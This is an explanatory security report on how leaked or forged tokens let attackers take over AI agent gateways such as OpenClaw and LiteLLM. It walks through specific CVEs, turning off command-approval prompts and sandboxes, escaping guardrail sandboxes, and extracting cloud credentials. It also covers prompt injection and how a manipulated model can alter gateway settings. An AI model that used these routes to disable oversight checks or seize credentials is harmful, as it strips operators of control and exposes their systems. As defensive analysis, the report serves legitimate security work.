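# Privilege escalation from leaked credentials in AI agent control planes

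## Agent gateways, tokens and administrative rights

An agent gateway is a server that people and programs use to direct AI agents, or that agents use to reach language models and tools. It stores the agents' settings and the keys to other services they use, and it carries out requests from anyone who presents a valid token. Privilege escalation means gaining rights beyond those an administrator granted. An outsider who obtains a leaked token can use it to escalate to administrative control of the gateway, its agents and the accounts they use.

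The gateway is part of an agent system's control plane, which sets configuration, permissions and routing. Separate machines carry out the agent's actions. An intruder who gets into the control plane can decide what all of those machines run, while one who gets into a single machine controls only that machine.

### The path of a request

When someone uses a laptop app to send an instruction to an agent on a remote server through OpenClaw, a widely used agent gateway, the app first opens a connection to the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* requires the app's first message to be a connection request, and the gateway drops the connection if it receives anything else. This message contains a token and a list of the permissions the app is requesting.

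The gateway then authenticates the caller. It checks the token and, in most cases, also requires the app to sign a fresh random value with the device's cryptographic key. A device the gateway has no record of normally needs an operator's approval, a step called pairing.

The gateway then determines what the caller is authorized to do. Its reply lists the permissions actually granted to the connection, as OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* specifies, and it checks permissions again on every later request. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, the gateway uses the details of each request to determine which permission is needed, and it refuses any type of request that the developers have not classified. Sending an ordinary message to an agent requires write permission, while changing the gateway's configuration requires administrative permission.

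The gateway passes the action on only after these checks. The action may go to an agent, which calls a model and uses tools, or directly to a single tool. It may also go to a node, which in OpenClaw is a paired phone or computer that carries out commands for the gateway. The results return over the same connection.

The risk from a leaked token depends heavily on its type. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use equally well, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A server that receives a copied bearer token cannot tell from the token itself whether the sender is the thief or the owner, so the standard requires protecting such tokens in storage and in transit. It also separates authentication from authorization in its error codes, with one error for an expired or revoked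 token and another for a valid token with too few rights.

Those rights take the form of scopes and roles. A scope is a named permission attached to a token, such as reading, writing or administering. A role is a named set of permissions assigned to a person or a client. There is no central registry of scopes, so each product defines its own, and "write" on one gateway may cover actions that another reserves for administrators. OpenClaw's developers use "role" both for the kind of connection (an operator, who gives instructions, or a node, which executes them) and for a named person's position in a team.

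Many gateways also have a shared secret, one token or password that every trusted operator uses. According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, anyone who presents the secret counts as a trusted operator of that gateway. On several of OpenClaw's web interfaces, the shared secret restores the full default set of operator permissions, even when the caller asked for fewer. The secret does not verify who is using it, so a team that shares one cannot use it to tell its members apart or to tell a member from a stranger.

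### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a gateway for personal and team agents that users host on their own machines. One long-lived process connects the agents to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord and other messaging services, so people can instruct an agent by sending it a message. Operators manage the same process through a command line, a web page or a desktop app. Nodes give it access to a camera, a screen, a location or the ability to run programs. OpenAI, where OpenClaw's founder runs a team, supports the project, and a foundation for it is being set up.

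OpenClaw grew very fast. The *OpenClaw Security Report* (2026), from the security firm CertiK, puts the project at more than 300,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub by mid-March 2026 and counts over 280 security advisories in about four months. The number of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, but CertiK also traces the problem to the design. The developers had assumed a trusted local environment, and actual deployments soon outgrew it.

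An attacker who can read the gateway's files can steal credentials and private data. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the configuration file may contain the gateway's tokens, and other files hold logins for messaging channels and model providers. A database stores access tokens for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to tools and data sources. Session transcripts on the same disk can include private messages, command output and passwords that someone pasted into a chat.

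OpenClaw's configuration determines who may message an agent, which tools the agent may use, and whether a command needs a person's approval before it runs. The defaults generally limit outsiders' access. OpenClaw's *Security* describes a gateway that, on a regular installation, accepts connections only from its own machine, and most messaging channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. Container images are a documented exception, since they expose the gateway to the network by default and leave authentication to the operator.

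### LiteLLM

LiteLLM instead sits between applications and model providers. It is a self-hosted server that gives an organisation's programs a single address for more than 100 providers. It forwards each request to the right provider and returns the answer in a common format. The gateway also records costs, enforces budgets and applies guardrails, which filter requests and responses. It can broker access to MCP tools and other agents as well.

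Programs that use LiteLLM do not need the providers' own keys. They present a virtual key, which LiteLLM issues and an administrator can restrict to certain models or a monthly budget. The master key is LiteLLM's version of a shared secret. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes it as the administrator's key, which can be used to create other keys. LiteLLM's *Production rollout* tells companies to keep the master key in a secret manager and give applications only virtual keys. In the same guide, administrators first sign in to the management page with the master key, then switch to the company's own login system in a later step.

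LiteLLM also assigns roles to people. According to its *Role-based Access Controls (RBAC)*, a proxy administrator has full control over every organisation, team and user on the server, while an ordinary internal user can make model requests and manage their own keys. When LiteLLM receives a virtual key, it looks up the key's owner to determine the caller's role. It then checks whether that role may access the requested function, and a second check inside the function should determine what the caller may do there.

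A virtual key that belongs to a proxy administrator can manage other keys, users and teams, unless someone has explicitly restricted the functions it may call. A key that an administrator created without naming an owner inherits none of those powers. Both keys have the same format, so anyone assessing a leak has to check the database to find out which kind was exposed.

LiteLLM's database also holds encrypted provider credentials and the register of connected tools and agents. The encryption uses a separate secret, the salt key. *Breaking LiteLLM*, Obsidian Security's account of several flaws its researchers found in 2026, notes that the salt key is stored on the gateway's host. An attacker who controls the host can therefore decrypt the credentials. Provider keys in configuration files are stored in plain text.

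### Why a gateway concentrates rights

A stolen login to an ordinary web application mostly exposes that application's data. A gateway must hold credentials for other systems because its purpose is to act on them. Obsidian Security's list of what a compromised LiteLLM server exposes includes the keys of every configured model provider, the access tokens of connected business software, and the prompts and responses that pass through the server.

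Besides credentials, the gateway server stores the rules that restrain the agent, such as the list of permitted tools and the requirement that a person approve certain commands. Anyone with an administrative token can change those rules. A safeguard that works well against a misbehaving agent may therefore offer little protection against a token holder, who can turn it off before giving the agent instructions. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, similarly locates the danger in the close coupling between authentication at the gateway and control over what gets executed, beyond the theft of the token itself.

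In most software, an attacker needs a serious bug to achieve remote code execution, which means running programs of their choosing on someone else's machine over a network. On an agent gateway, running commands remotely is often an intended feature. OpenClaw's default for a single trusted operator lets the agent run commands on the gateway's host or on a node without asking for approval. In LiteLLM, administrators can register tools that the gateway starts as programs on its own host. Obsidian Security calls this a trade-off rather than a bug, and advises operators to treat a proxy administrator as someone with access to the host.

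A trust boundary is the point where a system stops assuming good intent and starts enforcing checks. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one boundary per gateway. That boundary contains either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and the developers do not support sharing a gateway among people who might attack one another. They describe the roles and scopes within the boundary as guardrails for collaboration. This design is defensible for a personal assistant, but a leaked token can put an outsider inside the boundary, and the gateway was not built to defend against anyone there.

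### Administrative tokens and limited ones

What an attacker can do with a leaked token depends on the rights it already carries. An attacker with an administrative token has administrative rights from the first connection and needs no further flaw in the software, while one with a limited token must exploit a flaw to gain rights beyond those the token carries.

An early OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-25253, shows how little an attacker needs once an administrative token leaks. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for a known software vulnerability. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that a malicious web page could make OpenClaw's control page send out the user's stored token. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the victim's gateway, disable the safety controls and run commands. *Understanding and mitigating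 the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) similarly describes the outcome as full control of the victim's OpenClaw and code execution on the local machine. The bug lay entirely in how the token leaked, since the token's owner could already do everything the attacker did afterwards. OpenClaw's developers fixed the leak in version 2026.1.29, but an attacker who has already copied a token can still use it after the update while it remains valid.

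*ASTELD* (2026), a classification of AI agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, records that CVE-2026-32922 let a single request turn a pairing token, meant for managing device enrolment, into full administrative control with remote code execution. In LiteLLM, Obsidian Security's researchers found that an ordinary internal user could become a proxy administrator by combining two faulty permission checks. In both products, a token meant to have limited rights could give control of the whole server. A software update does help here, because it restores the token's original limits.

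An OpenClaw token with write permission is limited in that its holder cannot change the configuration, but the holder can still send messages, invoke tools and relay ordinary commands to nodes. If the gateway's agents have generous permissions, a thief might do most of the intended damage without escalating privileges.

Both routes differ from prompt injection, the better-known attack on AI agents. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and hopes that the model follows them. A token thief instead logs in and doesn't need to persuade a model of anything. OpenClaw's developers apply this distinction to security reports, closing those that show only prompt injection without a bypass of authentication, policy or the sandbox that confines the agent's tools. They advise operators to decide first who can talk to the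 agent, then where it can act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated.

An attacker can still combine the two attacks. An agent that can read files may be able to read the gateway's configuration, and OpenClaw's developers warn that anyone allowed to message a shared agent could use its tools to extract credentials the agent can access. If one of those credentials is the gateway's own token, an attacker who began by tricking the model can then connect as an operator.

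## How gateway tokens leak, and when none needs to be stolen

An attacker can get a gateway's credentials without tricking a model. In the OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-25253, the token leaked through its owner's browser. Other cases from 2026 involve a status report, a program on the same machine, a database, a message stream and a software package. The attacker may need a valid login or just a network connection, and the exposed credentials differ in what they can do.

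### Status reports and local traffic

OpenClaw agents can load skills, which are add-on packages for new tasks. A skill may depend on certain settings, so the gateway responds to status requests with a report of which settings are in place. Before version 2026.2.14, the report also included their values. OSV's *GHSA-8mh7-phf8-xgfm* (2026), an open vulnerability database's entry for this flaw (CVE-2026-26326), gives the example of a skill that required the whole Discord section of the configuration. The status report for such a skill could include the token OpenClaw uses to log in to Discord as a bot.

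An attacker needed a gateway token with read permission to exploit this flaw. OpenClaw restricts configuration access to clients with higher permissions, so the flaw exposed secrets that a limited client should not have been able to see. The credential in the documented example is for Discord and grants no rights on the gateway. Its holder can act as the bot, which puts the bot's users at risk, but cannot use it to become a gateway administrator. The gateway's own token can be stored in the same configuration file, and a skill that required that part of the file would in principle have exposed it too, though the advisory mentions no such skill.

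OpenClaw's developers cut the reply down to each setting's name and whether its requirement is met, and told users to replace any Discord tokens that read-only clients might have seen. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26326* (2026), the official record of the flaw, includes a 20 February assessment in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation.

CVE-2026-22174 exposed a more powerful credential, the gateway's token. OpenClaw can control Chrome through a debugging interface that Chrome opens on a local port (a numbered address for connections within the machine). OpenClaw first sends a short probe to check whether the browser is answering. According to OSV's *GHSA-v3j7-34xh-6g3w* (2026), versions up to 2026.2.21-2 attached the token to that probe. A program that had occupied the port in Chrome's place could read the token and use it to log in to the gateway. An analysis by the security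 company Miggo, also titled *GHSA-v3j7-34xh-6g3w*, traces the mistake to a function that allowed the token to be sent to any address on the local machine without checking that an OpenClaw service was listening there.

The attacker had to be able to run a program on the gateway's machine and take over the right port. Doing so gave them the gateway's shared secret, and with it a trusted operator's rights.

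OpenClaw's maintainers say the flaw does not change their security model for a standard installation, where one person owns the machine and trusts the programs that run under their account. This is reasonable, because a malicious program running under the owner's account could probably read the same token from the configuration file, so it gained little from the probe. The maintainers say the risk lies in shared hosts. On those machines, file permissions can keep one user from reading another's configuration, but any user can normally open a local port. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.22.

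### The database of keys

Both of those attackers started with either a token or a program on the machine. An attacker exploiting CVE-2026-42208 in LiteLLM needed only network access to the server.

LiteLLM looks up each submitted key in a database. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026) explains that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted the key into the text of the database query instead of passing it separately as data. An outsider could submit a "key" containing database commands, and the database would run them, which is called SQL injection. The attacker did not need a valid key because the faulty query ran in error-handling code while the server was still checking the key. A successful attacker could read the database and perhaps alter it.

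The rights an attacker could gain depended on which table they read. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for the security company Sysdig, highlights three tables. One holds the virtual keys, another the credentials for model providers, and the third the server's environment settings, which typically include the master key and the database login. An attacker with the master key would have full administrative rights and could use them from anywhere, because LiteLLM does not tie keys to a network address by default.

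A thief who reads the provider credentials from the database would still need the salt key to decrypt them, an obstacle Clark does not discuss. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's notice about the flaw, Dholakia and Jaffer say the practical impact depends on each server's configuration, network exposure, database permissions and stored data. That is vague, but it is consistent with a flaw whose worst outcome requires several conditions to be met.

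Someone tried to exploit the flaw within days of the advisory. LiteLLM had published the advisory on its project page on 20 April 2026, after releasing a fix. GitHub added it to its global advisory database, which feeds many companies' automatic alerts, on 24 April at 16:17 UTC. Sysdig recorded the first attempt on 26 April at 04:24 UTC, a little over five days after LiteLLM's announcement and 36 hours and seven minutes after GitHub's listing. Defenders who relied on those alerts therefore had about 36 hours to respond. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed the flaw only on 8 May, so a company that waited for that entry would have learned of the flaw twelve days after the first attempt.

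The requests Sysdig captured went straight to the three valuable tables. When one table name in lower case returned nothing, the sender retried it with the capital letters LiteLLM uses. Clark infers that the sender had studied LiteLLM's database layout or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw no use of stolen keys afterwards, so the requests are evidence of a well-prepared attempt but not of a successful theft.

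### An agent's message stream

Credentials also appear in what an agent reads and writes while it works. Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent manages a customer's cloud systems and can restart services and roll back faulty software releases. It streams its activity through a central hub, and a flaw in that hub, CVE-2026-32173, let people from unrelated organisations view the stream.

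The hub did require a token, but Yanir Tsarimi of Enclave AI found that an account at any organisation using Microsoft's identity service could obtain one (Network World, *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations*, 2026). The hub checked that the token was genuine and that Microsoft had issued it for this service, but not whether the caller belonged to the organisation that owned the agent or had any role there. Microsoft classified the flaw as improper authentication, but by Tsarimi's account much of what was missing was authorisation.

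Once connected, a listener received every event the hub sent out, including users' prompts, the agent's replies and reasoning, and each command the agent ran with its output.

An attacker needed an Azure account and the web address of the target's agent. A free account was enough, according to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure's SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)*, and Tsarimi described the addresses as predictable. The published accounts describe only listening and give no sign that an outsider could give the agent orders. The listener therefore gained whatever the agent displayed. In Enclave's test environment, a routine task led the agent to print deployment credentials for live web applications. These credentials carried rights over the applications, which were outside the agent's service.

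Alexander Hagenah, a cybersecurity researcher at the financial infrastructure operator SIX Group, told the article's author that the flaw did not automatically compromise a customer's infrastructure. He still considered it more valuable to an attacker than many read-only flaws, because the agent has already gathered knowledge of the system that an intruder normally works hard to collect. A listener can capture a secret only if connected when it is transmitted, and during a quiet week may learn a lot about the system without seeing a password. Keeping secrets out of the model's context would remove much of the chance of capturing one.

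Microsoft published the CVE record on 2 April 2026 (MITRE, *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026), and Enclave described the details on 20 April. Microsoft fixed the hub on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Customers could not tell whether anyone had listened, because the connections left no trace on their side. Enclave advised organisations that had used the agent during its preview to assume exposure and review any credentials that might have appeared in its conversations or command output.

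### A malicious software package

In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public package index from which Python developers commonly install it. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March, starting at 10:39 UTC, before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code appears to have searched the machine for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used for remote logins. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the company.

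The attackers probably got their access through a security tool. In *Security Townhall Updates*, a written version of a meeting that LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer held for users, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain that the company's build system ran a vulnerability scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. They believe a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a scan. Every build step shared one environment, which held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM's packages as environment variables, so the scanner could read them even though it didn't need them. The attackers then uploaded their own packages directly to PyPI. The project's main source code was not compromised.

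The compromise of Trivy had itself begun with a stolen token. According to a report quoted in Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, an automated bot took an access token from the Trivy project on 28 February. Trivy's maker, Aqua, repaired the visible damage but left some access open, and a group called TeamPCP used that remaining access three weeks later. In five days the group moved through five software distribution systems, ending with PyPI. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) attributed the LiteLLM compromise to TeamPCP a day after it happened. The group also claimed it publicly, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*.

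TeamPCP needed LiteLLM's publishing credentials, and then people who would install the package during those 40 minutes. It did not need a connection to any victim's gateway. On each machine, it could gain the rights granted by every secret within reach. On a server that runs LiteLLM as a gateway, the environment variables may include the master key and the model providers' keys, so a thief could have gained administrative rights over the gateway before sending it a request.

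No one has published a count of gateways that lost a master key this way, and some were never at risk. LiteLLM's official container image uses fixed versions of its components and did not include the malicious packages, and the company's hosted service was also unaffected. The people exposed were those who installed LiteLLM from PyPI without specifying a version. Some may not have known they were using it, since other agent tools install it as a dependency. A developer's laptop might hold no gateway token, but its cloud credentials could be just as useful to a thief.

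LiteLLM released version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt release system on 30 March, with none of the malicious code. Dholakia and Jaff had reported in their update that, based on their investigation so far, no unauthenticated attack on the gateway was possible. But 1.83.0 has the SQL injection flaw, which LiteLLM fixed only in 1.83.7. An operator who moved to 1.83.0 and then stopped updating was still open to attack by outsiders.

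### Default keys and missing keys

Some operators leave their gateways open, so attackers don't need to steal a token. LiteLLM's setup guide includes an example master key, with a warning to replace it before any real use. The cloud-security company Wiz checked 3,074 publicly accessible LiteLLM gateways and found that 9.6% accepted the example key or required no authentication (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*).

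The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the example key worked on 294 gateways. The operators of 191 of these had set no master key, so the servers would have accepted any string. The other 103 used the guide's example key as their master key.

Both mistakes gave outsiders administrator rights. Setting a master key also turns on LiteLLM's authentication, so before version 1.82.0-stable, a gateway that started without one treated every caller as an administrator. An attacker needed a network connection to the server and, at most, a look at the public setup guide. Wiz also found ways for an administrator to run code on the gateway's host, and on these servers anyone could use them.

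Wiz took its list of gateways from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, in a single scan in February 2026. If the 3,074 servers were a random sample, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. But Shodan can find only servers that answer from the open internet, so the scan gives no rate for the many gateways that companies keep on internal networks. A working example key also doesn't prove that there was anything worth stealing, since some of the 294 may have been forgotten experiments or decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

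When Wiz searched again in August, it found more than 85,000 instances and judged that most were decoys or test systems. Comparing the February and August counts therefore cannot show whether careless configuration has become more or less common. The February scan does show that a few hundred servers on the open internet would have given administrative rights to anyone who connected, and that about two-thirds of them had no master key.

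LiteLLM's security policy does not count attacks as vulnerabilities if they depend on a setup mistake, such as failing to set a master key. This is partly fair, since the guide carries its warning and an operator can change the key without waiting for an update. But the example key was still in the guide on 9 September 2026, and accepting a publicly known key makes the mistake easy. A gateway that refused to start with the example key, or with none, would have prevented all 294 cases.

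### Servers that accepted any token

A strong secret token does not protect a server that also accepts wrong ones. PraisonAI, a system for running teams of agents, had this flaw in its MCP server, which lets other programs use its agents and tools. According to the NVD entry for CVE-2026-34953, a function looked up the caller's token in a store of known tokens and reported it as valid if it was not there. The store is empty by default, so a new installation accepted any token. Adding real tokens would not have helped, because a made-up token would still have been missing from the store.

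PraisonAI's server gave any caller with a made-up token access to every registered tool and agent capability. According to Positive Technologies' *Praisonai · Praisonai · CVE-2026-34953*, these included running agents and workflows, reading and writing files in a container, and loading new skills. The attacker needed only a network path to the server, which by default listened on all of its machine's network interfaces. PraisonAI's developers fixed the token check in version 4.5.97.

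LiteLLM's CVE-2026-59822 had a similar effect, but the developers' mistake is easier to understand. The part of LiteLLM that handles MCP connections accepts either an ordinary LiteLLM key or a token from an outside service such as GitHub or Atlassian, which LiteLLM forwards for that service to validate. These outside tokens don't match any LiteLLM key, so the code had to let some unrecognised tokens through.

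Shriki explains that when a token failed LiteLLM's own check, the code discarded the failure, substituted an empty identity and continued as though the caller had logged in. It treated a meaningless string the same as a genuine GitHub token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) confirms that an attacker could then list and call the gateway's MCP tools and reach the services connected to them.

The attacker again needed only a network connection. The empty identity carried fewer rights than the master key and did not make the attacker an administrator, but it could reach any tool server that the operator had opened to every key. LiteLLM's documentation recommends that setting for low-risk tools, such as calendars and internal knowledge bases, so an operator who followed the advice would have exposed little else. Opening a database tool to every key, however, would have let strangers run queries.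 An outside service that checks tokens independently should still reject a made-up one, so the greatest exposure is likely to come from tools that the gateway reaches with its own credentials.

Wiz confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of internet-facing gateways. CISA has since added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and Wiz's decoy servers recorded attacks. Version 1.84.0 fixed the flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail*. Replacing the master key before the fix would not have kept attackers out, because they did not need a valid key. An investigator who searched the gateway's records for misuse of a particular key could also have missed the intrusion.

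## What an attacker can do with an administrative token

An attacker with an administrative token for an OpenClaw gateway can turn off its safeguards and run commands on its owner's computer. CVE-2026-25253 is the best-documented example, because two teams independently found the flaw in January 2026 and each built a working attack. An attacker with administrative rights on a LiteLLM gateway can gain control of its server, its cloud account and the coding agents that receive model responses through it.

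### From a link to a stolen token

OpenClaw's control page keeps the gateway's token in the operator's browser. Before version 2026.1.29, a link to this page could specify which gateway to connect to. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how three steps, each harmless alone, together leaked this token. The page saved the address from the link without checking it, connected to that address as soon as it loaded, and sent the stored token in its first message. If the address was an attacker's server, the attacker received the token. The victim did not have to type or approve anything, and a malicious website could open the link for them.

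Mav Levin, a researcher at the security company depthfirst, built his attack after the company's code-scanning system flagged these steps. Another security company, Ethiack, found the same leak by testing a running gateway. According to Branquinho's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (2026), Ethiack gave an AI testing system the gateway's address on 26 January, and the system confirmed the leak about an hour and 40 minutes later. OpenClaw's developers had a fix in their main code by the evening of 28 January and released it on 30 January. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) appeared on 1 February, the day depthfirst published its account.

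If the gateway accepted connections from the internet, the thief could log in at once. But most people ran OpenClaw on their own computers, where the gateway accepted connections only from the same machine, so a thief elsewhere could not use the token directly.

### Why listening only locally did not help

A server that accepts only local connections keeps out other computers, but the owner's browser runs on the same machine and executes code from every website the owner visits. The browser's same-origin policy generally stops a page on one site from reading responses from another, including a server on the owner's own computer.

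The policy does not cover WebSockets, the long-lived connections that OpenClaw's control page uses. When a page opens one, the browser reports which site the page came from, and the server must accept or reject the connection. OpenClaw's gateway did not check the site, so a malicious page could connect from the victim's browser to the victim's own gateway and log in with the token it had just stolen.

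A firewall that blocked incoming traffic would not have prevented this either, because the browser opened both connections, one outward to the attacker's server and one within the machine. Branquinho notes that Chrome had a feature to ask the user before letting a website reach the local network, but it was off by default in version 144, the stable release at the time.

The gateway's device check did not stop the attack. Branquinho's malicious page carried out the signing step itself, and the gateway opened a session. An operator would normally have had to approve the new device, but the gateway seems to have been approving new local devices automatically, since a fix the following month ended automatic approval for some browser connections.

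### Turning off approvals and the sandbox

The stolen token carried permission to administer the gateway and manage command approvals. OpenClaw could require the user's approval before running a dangerous command, and an operator could confine the agent's commands to a container, isolated from the rest of the computer. Levin's attack turned off both protections through the gateway's ordinary interface. One request disabled the gateway's approval prompts, and another made it run commands directly on the host. A third ran a command of his choosing. According to depthfirst, the whole sequence took milliseconds after the victim opened the page.

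Levin didn't need to find a flaw in the container, since an administrator is allowed to decide whether the gateway uses it.

depthfirst presents the direct attack on an internet-facing gateway as more limited, with no way around the sandbox and no code execution. That seems too cautious. The token has the same rights whichever way the attacker connects, so a thief who logs in directly should be able to change the same settings. SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* describes exactly that shorter route, in which the attacker reconnects to the gateway with the stolen token and goes on to run code.

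After logging in, Branquinho's attack instead sent the agent a message asking it to run commands and return the results. This relies on the agent's cooperation and on permissive settings, but it needs only write permission.

Levin told The Hacker News (2026) by email that OpenClaw's developers built the sandbox and the approval prompts to contain a misbehaving language model, such as one manipulated by a prompt injection. He added that these defences do not limit the damage from a stolen token, though users might expect them to. His point applies to any gateway whose administrators can turn off its safeguards through the same interface.

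OpenClaw's developers could make this harder, for instance by requiring someone at the machine to confirm any change that weakens a safeguard. That would make remote administration less convenient, and people run a personal agent on a server partly to manage it from elsewhere. A limit outside the gateway's control, such as a restricted operating-system account, avoids this trade-off because the gateway's administrator cannot remove it with a token.

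The developers have since tightened the limits on which gateway settings an agent can change. OpenClaw gives some agents a tool for changing these settings. Before version 2026.4.23, the tool relied on a list of forbidden settings, which had not kept up as the configuration grew. According to OSV, a manipulated model with access to the tool could change how the gateway ran commands or forwarded credentials, and its changes could survive a restart. The tool now allows changes only to settings the developers have explicitly permitted. An operator with an administrative token can still change the other settings directly, because the fix restricts only changes made by an agent.

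### What the OpenClaw fix changed

Since version 2026.1.29, the control page has asked the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting to it, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026). This stops the silent leak behind the flaw's severity score of 8.8 out of 10. A user can still approve a malicious address by mistake, and the fix does not change the token's rights.

The first fix also left the gateway open to connections from other websites. According to SonicWall's analysis, later updates added the missing check. The gateway now accepts a browser connection only if the page came from the gateway's own address, if both the page and the request are local, or if the operator has listed the site as trusted.

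The developers took several releases to apply this check consistently. The security company Rapid7 describes a related flaw, CVE-2026-26317, in OpenClaw's browser-control service. Until version 2026.2.14, a malicious site could use that service to open tabs or alter cookies on a victim's machine, even though the service listened only locally. According to Miggo, versions up to 2026.2.24 still let some web pages connect to the gateway and try to guess its password. An attacker who guessed correctly got an operator's session without stealing anything. The next release extended the origin check to those connections and limited repeated failed logins, including local ones, which had been exempt.

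### Running code through LiteLLM's guardrails

LiteLLM's administrators can write their own guardrails in Python, for example to remove customers' names from prompts before they reach a model provider. The gateway runs this code on its own server, in a sandbox meant to isolate it from everything else there. Researchers found two ways out of the sandbox, and either one let an administrator run any program the server could run.

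One flaw was in LiteLLM's function for testing a guardrail before using it. LiteLLM searched the submitted code for forbidden expressions, but the security firm X41 D-Sec showed that a program could evade the search by modifying itself while running, so the expressions never appeared in the submitted code. According to LiteLLM's advisory for the flaw (CVE-2026-40217), reproduced in Vulners' *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail*, the default container image runs the gateway as root, the account with full rights over a Linux system.

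Obsidian Security's researchers found the other flaw in the function that registers a guardrail for actual use, where LiteLLM did not search the code at all. The sandbox was also faulty. LiteLLM gave Python a short list of functions the guardrail could use, but Python adds its built-in functions to such a list unless the programmer explicitly replaces them. The guardrail's code could therefore open files and start other programs.

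Wiz also reported a flaw in guardrail registration, CVE-2026-59821. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* explains that the submitted code ran as soon as an administrator registered the guardrail, with no model request needed. This appears to be the same weakness that Obsidian's researchers filed under CVE-2026-40217, and both accounts identify 1.82.0 as the release that changed registration.

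The test function took longer to repair. LiteLLM's first patch, on 24 February 2026, restricted both functions to administrators and removed Python's built-in functions from the sandbox, but X41's method still worked. In April the developers replaced the search for forbidden expressions with an established sandbox for Python code. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester* lists CVE-2026-40217 as affecting versions from 1.81.8 up to, but not including, 1.83.10.

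Before the February patch, an ordinary user could also reach these functions through CVE-2026-47101, a flaw in LiteLLM's permission checks. If an operator had kept the example master key on a version older than 1.82.0, an outsider could run code as root inside the gateway's container with one request.

Root access inside a container does not automatically give an attacker root on the host machine. This may matter little to an attacker who wants secrets, because the gateway needs its master key, salt key and database login inside the container to work.

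### Starting programs as tool servers

Administrators can still execute code after the guardrail patches because they can register MCP tool servers that LiteLLM starts on its own host. LiteLLM allows only certain programs for this, but one of them is designed to download and start other software. Obsidian Security's researchers used it to open a remote command session as root.

They did this on version 1.88.0, which came after the fixes for all the LiteLLM flaws described so far. An attacker with a valid administrative key could therefore take over a fully patched gateway without any new vulnerability. LiteLLM's developers may have restricted the feature in later releases, but patching the earlier flaws does not close this route, because the feature is designed to start local programs.

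The guardrail sandbox mattered even though an administrator could already run programs, partly because the flaws did not always require administrator access. Until version 1.82.0, an ordinary user could go straight from a permission flaw to code execution. The patch forced such a user to become an administrator first. The new sandbox may also limit the damage from a carelessly written or faulty guardrail. It offers much less protection against a thief with the master key, who can run programs by registering a tool server.

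### Credentials for other systems

An attacker with an administrative token can also use LiteLLM to get cloud credentials without running code on its server. LiteLLM supports pass-through routes, which forward requests to another web address, and Shriki found that it does not check the address an administrator chooses. Cloud servers can usually reach an internal metadata service that gives programs temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. Outsiders cannot contact this service directly, but the attacker can create a route that makes LiteLLM contact it and return the response.

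Amazon's newer version of the service, IMDSv2, is meant to block this kind of indirect request by requiring special headers, which are extra fields sent with a web request. An attacker who controls only the destination usually can't add them. But LiteLLM also forwards the caller's headers, so the protection fails, according to Expert Insights.

LiteLLM has not fixed this, and Wiz considers it intended behaviour where a company trusts its administrators. The damage depends on the rights the company has given the gateway's server. If the server is allowed only to call AI models, an attacker can run up a large bill. If it can also read storage or manage other machines, the attacker can do that too.

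A leak at the company behind LiteLLM shows how far an attacker can get with the credentials inside a control plane. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reports that on 27 May 2026 someone published a configuration file containing the master key to the company's LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running coding agents. The company quickly replaced the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to log in.

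The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, though the company could have given the platform a separate account with narrow rights. The attacker extracted the token and gained owner-level access to every repository. GitHub asks owners to authenticate again before some sensitive actions, but it did not apply that check to this type of token.

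The attacker then ran automated jobs in the company's repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. With several identities, they could propose a change as one person and approve it as another. They tried to use this method to redirect the release system to a malicious copy of LiteLLM, but could not get the approval that the release repository required. They then used the owner's token to turn off that requirement.

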